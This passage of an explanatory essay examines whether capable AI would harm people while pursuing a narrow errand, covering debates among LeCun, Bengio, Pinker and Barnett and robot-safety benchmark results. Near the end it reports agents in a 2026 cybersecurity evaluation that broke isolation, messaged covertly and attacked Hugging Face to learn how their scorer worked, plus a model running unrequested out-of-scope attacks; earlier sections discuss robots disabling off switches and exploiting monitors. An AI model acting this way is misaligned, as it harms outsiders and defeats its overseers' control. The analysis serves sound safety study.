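Miles was equally reluctant to say what the AI would do. A very capable system would probably find a better plan than any bad one he named, making his prediction wrong. Greenberg replied that the argument requires only that many harmful plans exist and that nothing guarantees the system will avoid them all, and Miles agreed. This defence makes the argument more cautious but harder to test. If a critic shows that a robot is unlikely to resist its owner to make a cup of tea, Miles can accept this and keep his general claim.

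### LeCun and Bengio in 2026

LeCun still thinks designers should put safeguards into an AI's objective, and he is now more specific about how. In a February 2026 post, reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he argues that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He wants machines that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them, and that are built so that they must obey guardrails. He considers large language models intrinsically unsafe because he thinks they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text.

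*Learning Abstractions*, a conversation published by LeCun and Manyika (2026), describes how such a machine would plan. Its world model would predict the next state of the world from the present state and an imagined action. Somebody specifies a target state, and an optimisation procedure searches for a sequence of actions that leads there. Except for the guardrails, this is very nearly the machine in the tea errand. In 2019 LeCun said that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine driven by an objective. He is now working on the parts of such a machine as executive chairman of the company AMI Labs.

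He does not think it is close, because he expects the field still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs. He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain. He said of AI research assistants that even if they are better at research than scientists, "we will still be their boss". But a machine that must obey its guardrails will avoid breaking the vase only if one of those guardrails covers it.

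Bengio, who mediated in 2019, has since become more worried. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he warned of self-preservation and deception in AI agents, and said that ChatGPT had made him realise that AI was advancing much faster than he and his colleagues had anticipated. He proposed a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. In his post, LeCun attacks this idea as a call for AI without any goals.

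Bengio's own account in 2026 is less sweeping. He told Wiblin that he could have communicated the idea better, and that people are demanding and building agents with goals. For the short term, he suggests improving the guardrails that companies already place around agents they don't trust by adding a predictor that has no goals. For the tea robot, such a predictor might estimate the chance that the next trip will hurt the baby, and a separate rule would stop the robot if the estimate was too high. Since the predictor doesn't have the goal of getting the tea, that goal can't bias its estimate downward.

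The monitor could still be wrong, and Bengio himself explained in 2019 why that matters. LeCun had suggested that a second AI could set the first one's objectives, like the discriminator in an image-generating system, which judges whether the generator's pictures look real. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that training a generator against a fixed one doesn't work because the generator settles on a single kind of output. A robot that optimised its plans against a fixed monitor might likewise settle on the dangerous trips that the monitor wrongly rated as safe.

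## Whether understanding the request removes the problem

The tea robot can plan a route, carry a full cup and fight off its owner, yet it will run over a baby to obey the order "bring me tea". Many critics find this implausible. They argue that a machine clever enough to fetch a drink in a real house would know that the request doesn't permit harm, so nobody would need to tell it to avoid the baby.

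### Too clever for such a mistake

The psychologist Steven Pinker made this objection in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article he adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He calls stories about a machine that floods a town to maintain a dam's water level, or one that turns the universe into paper clips, self-refuting. He argues that they assume designers would hand over control without testing, which is the assumption disputed in the safeguards debate. They also assume that a machine could be brilliant enough to transmute elements but still cause havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". For Pinker, weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, so engineers couldn't forget to install them. He writes that a robot told to "Kill the light" would shoot it only in a television comedy.

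In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) responds to Russell's example of a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by eliminating people. Mitchell doubts that anyone could insert an objective into a generally intelligent machine. She argues that its objectives would develop along with its other qualities as it lived among people, and that "common sense, values and social judgment" would temper its pursuit of them. She concedes that she can't prove that general intelligence is inseparable from human traits such as emotion and bias.

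The forum post *Fetch The Coffee!*, a reaction to the 2019 debate between Russell and LeCun, applies the objection to an errand by contrasting two robots. The "Javan Roomba" is a simple machine with a cup holder on top. Its programmers have decided in advance what coffee is and how much to bring, so it can't scheme, though it may scald someone's ankle. The "Promethean Servant" has no built-in knowledge of coffee and could just as well run a different errand, such as asking a colleague about a meeting. It has to work out from general principles whose coffee to bring, that it shouldn't freeze the coffee to prevent spills, and that downloading a picture of a cup doesn't count.

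Russell's story seems to need a servant that gets all of this right but still concludes that killing someone on the way is fine. The post suggests that the principles behind the right answers would probably rule out killing too, so it may be hard to build a generally intelligent machine without getting "at least some safeguards for free". It also complains that Russell's wording conflates the two robots. In his toy model, "fetch the coffee" is only a label on a reward and the human's off switch is only a button, but readers picture a servant who understands English.

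The complaint about wording is fair. Russell's derivation works whatever the labels are, but the labels make it seem to describe a household servant.

### Understanding a wish without sharing it

The standard reply is that a machine can know what people want without being motivated by it. Suppose the tea robot understands its owner perfectly and predicts that the short route would horrify her. It still takes that route because her horror doesn't affect its score. It may even use its understanding against her by waiting until she leaves the room.

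Pinker himself provides the premise for this reply. He writes, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," to explain why an intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone. By the same reasoning, it need not want to spare the baby either. People can also understand a wish without wanting to fulfill it, as a con artist often does with his victim.

The reply is less effective against Mitchell, who denies that knowledge and motives would develop separately. It shows that a machine could understand its owner perfectly and still be scored only on tea, but not that developers are likely to produce such a machine. Mitchell's position is also unproven, since she offers no proof that they couldn't produce one.

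A commenter on *Fetch The Coffee!* located the danger in the objective behind the errand. The Promethean Servant's objective is to satisfy requests, and it fetches coffee only as a means to that end. If that objective is slightly wrong, the servant might bring excellent coffee upstairs while breeding creatures in the basement whose requests are easy to satisfy. Its good sense about coffee would be no evidence of what it was doing in the basement, and it would lie if asked. The example is far-fetched, but it shows how a robot can interpret each errand correctly while serving a higher objective that nobody has checked.

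The post's author hoped that uncertainty about what "fetch the coffee" means would help, much as in Russell's own remedy. The commenter replied that a machine would then maximise its expected score over all the plausible interpretations, so a great deal would depend on how it weighed them. Some illustrative numbers show why. Suppose the robot is 99.9 per cent sure that its owner wants one cup and gives a 0.1 per cent chance to the reading that every extra cup is worth another point. One cup scores 1 on either reading. Seizing the neighbourhood's supplies to make a million cups scores −100 on the ordinary reading and 1,000,000 on the odd one:

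0.999 × (−100) + 0.001 × 1,000,000 ≈ 900

The robot seizes the supplies even though it is almost certain that she doesn't want it to. The designer could prevent this by limiting how much any one interpretation of her request can add to a plan's score. If every interpretation had to score plans between 0 and 1, the plan to make a single cup would easily score highest. Understanding the request therefore helps, but the robot also needs a sensible rule for acting on that understanding.

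### A request in ordinary language

All three stories start with a reward written for a single errand. Many current robots use language models instead, so nobody writes a reward for making a particular cup of tea. The owner types or speaks a request, a model trained on enormous amounts of text and images uses the request and a view of the room to plan the steps, and a second model turns those steps into movement.

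In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed the idea of building Isaac Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws "are in English". Their own method now places English rules, which they call a constitution, at the start of a model's prompt. Models helped write the rules by describing accidents that could happen in photographed homes and offices, then proposing ways to avoid them.

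Even so, the model objected to cutting a banana during a live trial because one of its rules protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that a model needs common sense to interpret its constitution. They give the example of an order to make as many paper clips as possible, which a sensible reader would not take to mean turning every atom in the universe into paper clips.

One of their experiments bears on the difference between knowing what people want and wanting it too. The researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether various instructions were undesirable, and its answers matched people's judgements 83.6 per cent of the time. When they told the model to act as an adversary whose sense of good and bad was reversed, agreement fell to 33.6 per cent, well below the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing. The model was still using its knowledge of what people prefer, but to give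 the opposite answer.

With the best constitution, which was almost 300,000 characters long, the model matched people's judgements 87.7 per cent of the time normally and 80.9 per cent as an adversary. The comparison somewhat favours constitutions, because the model without one had to answer a vaguer question. The researchers told the model to reverse its values, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would do so unprompted.

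### Barnett's argument

If a language model can already tell which outcomes people would object to, researchers may have largely solved the problem in the vase story. Matthew Barnett argued for a version of this view in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). The post concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group whose members, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had long warned that alignment would be hard. By 2023 GPT-4 seemed to follow people's directions and stay within moral limits fairly well, and Barnett asked whether MIRI's members should now consider part of the alignment problem easier.

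Barnett's claim is narrower than Pinker's. It concerns whether people can obtain a usable specification of human values, meaning a function that gives the value of any outcome, and he emphasises that he isn't accusing MIRI of having expected AI systems to misunderstand those values. In principle, someone could connect that function to a general-purpose maximiser and get a benevolent machine. An AI that merely understands values isn't enough, he explains, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 readily answers questions about which outcomes are good, and he thinks its answers are close to an ordinary person's.

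Barnett's argument weakens the vase example, which depends on how hard it is to list every disruption in advance. A language model can judge each disruption as it comes up, such as a broken vase, a shorted socket or keys in the wrong drawer. The argument weakens the coffee example less, because that robot disables its off switch whether or not anyone has a good description of what its owner values.

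One answer to Barnett is that specifying values was never the hardest part, because a machine still has to act on the specification. He accepts that these are separate problems, so this answer does not refute his narrower claim. A robot that cleaned a room well without breaking the vase and let its owner switch it off would still be good evidence that people had overcome some of the difficulty.

Another answer is that an approximate specification may work for a weak optimiser and fail for a strong one. Suppose a language model checks a robot's plans and wrongly approves one harmful shortcut in a thousand. The table shows the chance that it approves at least one, if its errors are independent.

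| Harmful shortcuts the robot considers | Chance that the model approves at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

A robot looking for the fastest approved plan would then settle on a shortcut that the model had wrongly approved, as it might with a fixed monitor. The same model could work well as an adviser to a robot that considers only a few ordinary plans. Barnett's point is therefore less reassuring the harder the robot searches.

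### Where a score comes back

Developers use rewards in training, even though nobody writes one for a single cup of tea. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers commonly improve it with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. A company could train a household robot the same way, on thousands of simulated errands, rewarding it whenever a camera detects the cup on the desk.

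Suppose that in 990 out of 1,000 training errands, the camera records a success when the robot does what the owner wants. In the other 10, the robot can get the cup to the desk only by breaking something outside the camera's view, and the owner would rather go without tea. A model that follows her wishes earns 990 points, while one that does whatever makes the camera record a success earns all 1,000. Training therefore slightly favours the second model, even if both understand her perfectly.

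The pressure might have no effect, because the robot may never try the harmful shortcut during training. Turner's point that a trained model need not adopt its reward as a goal also applies here. But the example shows how a model that began with a good sense of what people mean could become worse at acting on it. This concern has empirical support, since over-optimisation has been measured in language models.

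Developers can also use the same method to reward caution. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) trained models, partly by reinforcement learning, to reason about a robot's physical limits before answering. These models did better on the paper's safety tests than all the leading general models in the comparison.

### Household robots put to the test

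A model that understands values can protect a vase only if it notices the vase. Several groups have tested this, and their results help distinguish harm a robot causes through lack of skill or attention from harm it causes knowingly for the sake of its task.

Jindal and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, made the second version of ASIMOV, a benchmark started by Sermanet and colleagues. They based written scenarios on American hospital reports, such as one of a three-year-old with his grandmother's pill in his mouth. They also generated short videos of accidents, and images in which a model must point to objects a robot could safely handle.

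GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in 92.3 per cent of the written scenarios on average. They did worse at judging the effect of an action, where the best score was 74 per cent. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 points lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. When the models were given instructions about a robot's limits, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms, they still pointed to unsuitable objects in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases.

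In a timing test on the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury was off by about 0.75 seconds on average. A robot moving at one metre per second travels 0.75 metres in that time, which could be the whole distance between it and the baby.

These are mostly tests of judgement, and a model may give the right answer to a question but behave differently when carrying out a task. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of the safety of AI-controlled robots, calls static tests of language models a "useful but limited reference" for this reason. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *IS-Bench*, had models carry out tasks in a simulated home. Their 161 scenarios contain 388 hazards, some of which appear only as the robot works. For example, a robot told to put an apple on a plate may open the cupboard and find the plate is dirty. The robot fails if it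 wipes the plate only after putting the apple on it, even though the final scene looks fine.

The table gives results for two models under three kinds of prompt. The last column is the share of safety conditions the model met, out of those that applied to its actions.

| Model and prompt | Finished | Finished safely | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general reminder to be careful | 81.3% | 33.8% | 61.5% |
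| GPT-4o, asked to identify hazards first | 53.8% | 33.8% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o, told the safety conditions | 76.3% | 67.5% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general reminder to be careful | 78.8% | 42.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to identify hazards first | 75.0% | 52.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told the safety conditions | 66.3% | 58.8% | 92.2% |

With only a general reminder about safety, GPT-4o broke a safety condition in more than half of the tasks it finished. It was especially poor at taking precautions needed before a risky step, such as moving a bottle of oil away before lighting the stove. It took 16.7 per cent of these precautions, but 94.1 per cent once Lu and colleagues told it the safety conditions.

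The first and third rows show behavior like that of the tea robot, which protects what somebody has mentioned and ignores the rest, but the cause appears to be different. GPT-4o nearly always complied with a condition added to the prompt, even though no reward depended on it. The tea robot would ignore a reminder about the vase unless someone changed its objective. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is noticing risks. But these averages don't show how often a model identified a hazard itself and then ignored it, which would be better evidence of indifference.

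Asking GPT-4o to identify hazards first cut the share of tasks it finished unsafely from 47.5 to 20 per cent. It finished as many tasks safely as before, so it finished far fewer overall.

The simulated homes had no other people moving about, so they contained nothing like a baby crawling into the corridor. Other tests show an even more basic lack of skill. In Butter-Bench, published in 2025 by the company Andon Labs, language models steered a robot vacuum cleaner through the parts of an errand to deliver butter. The best model scored 40 per cent, while people averaged 95. Scores this low give little evidence of what a robot would sacrifice to complete an errand.

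All these scores are for models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) describes Google DeepMind's new planning model as the company's safest yet for robots at obeying safety constraints and responding to people nearby. It also introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure. These abilities are closer to what the tea robot lacks than the ability to name an injury is, but the announcement gives no scores.

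In IS-Bench and the earlier ASIMOV tests, a model gains little by ignoring a hazard it knows about. A test closer to the tea story would include the vase in the robot's information, score the short route clearly higher, and record which route the robot takes.

### Software agents that exceeded their task

Software agents have come closer to facing that choice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to want mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather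 than to steal the answers.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found related behaviour in simulation. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse were off during the Astra tests, so the results don't show how often the released product would do this.

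Breaking into a company takes skill and persistence, so clumsiness can't explain these cases as it might explain a dirty plate. Like the tea robot, the agents at Hugging Face harmed an outsider who had no part in their task, and METR's account of their motive doesn't involve hatred or a wish for power. These cases are also evidence against the strong form of Pinker's objection, because agents that could read instructions and coordinate in ordinary language still went far beyond what their developers wanted.

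However, these agents don't seem to have had the tea robot's narrow goal of getting tea onto the desk. They were apparently interested in how someone would measure their success, which makes them more like the cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it sees no mess. One might expect this interest if reinforcement learning had taught them to care about scores, but METR's finding about their motive doesn't establish how they acquired it.

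Their behaviour was also less uniform than an optimiser's. The tea robot makes the same choice whenever the numbers are the same, but about 500 of the agents stayed out of the attack, and Astra didn't complete an attack in about 71 per cent of runs. The agents may have had different information, and some attempts may have failed. But the variation could also mean that training had given the models a tendency to overstep in some circumstances, rather than a fixed objective that they always pursued.

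Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation are told to attack something, so their fault was failing to stop at the limits of the task. They are more like a demolition robot that knocks down the right wall and then starts on the neighbour's than a servant carrying tea. These cases are therefore stronger evidence that capable agents may ignore the limits of a dangerous job than that they would make a harmless errand dangerous.

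The rise from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent does not necessarily mean that the newer model was more willing to overstep. The figures count completed attacks, so a more skilful model would have a higher rate even if it did not attempt them more often. For the same reason, a household robot that seldom finishes an errand may seem safer than it is.
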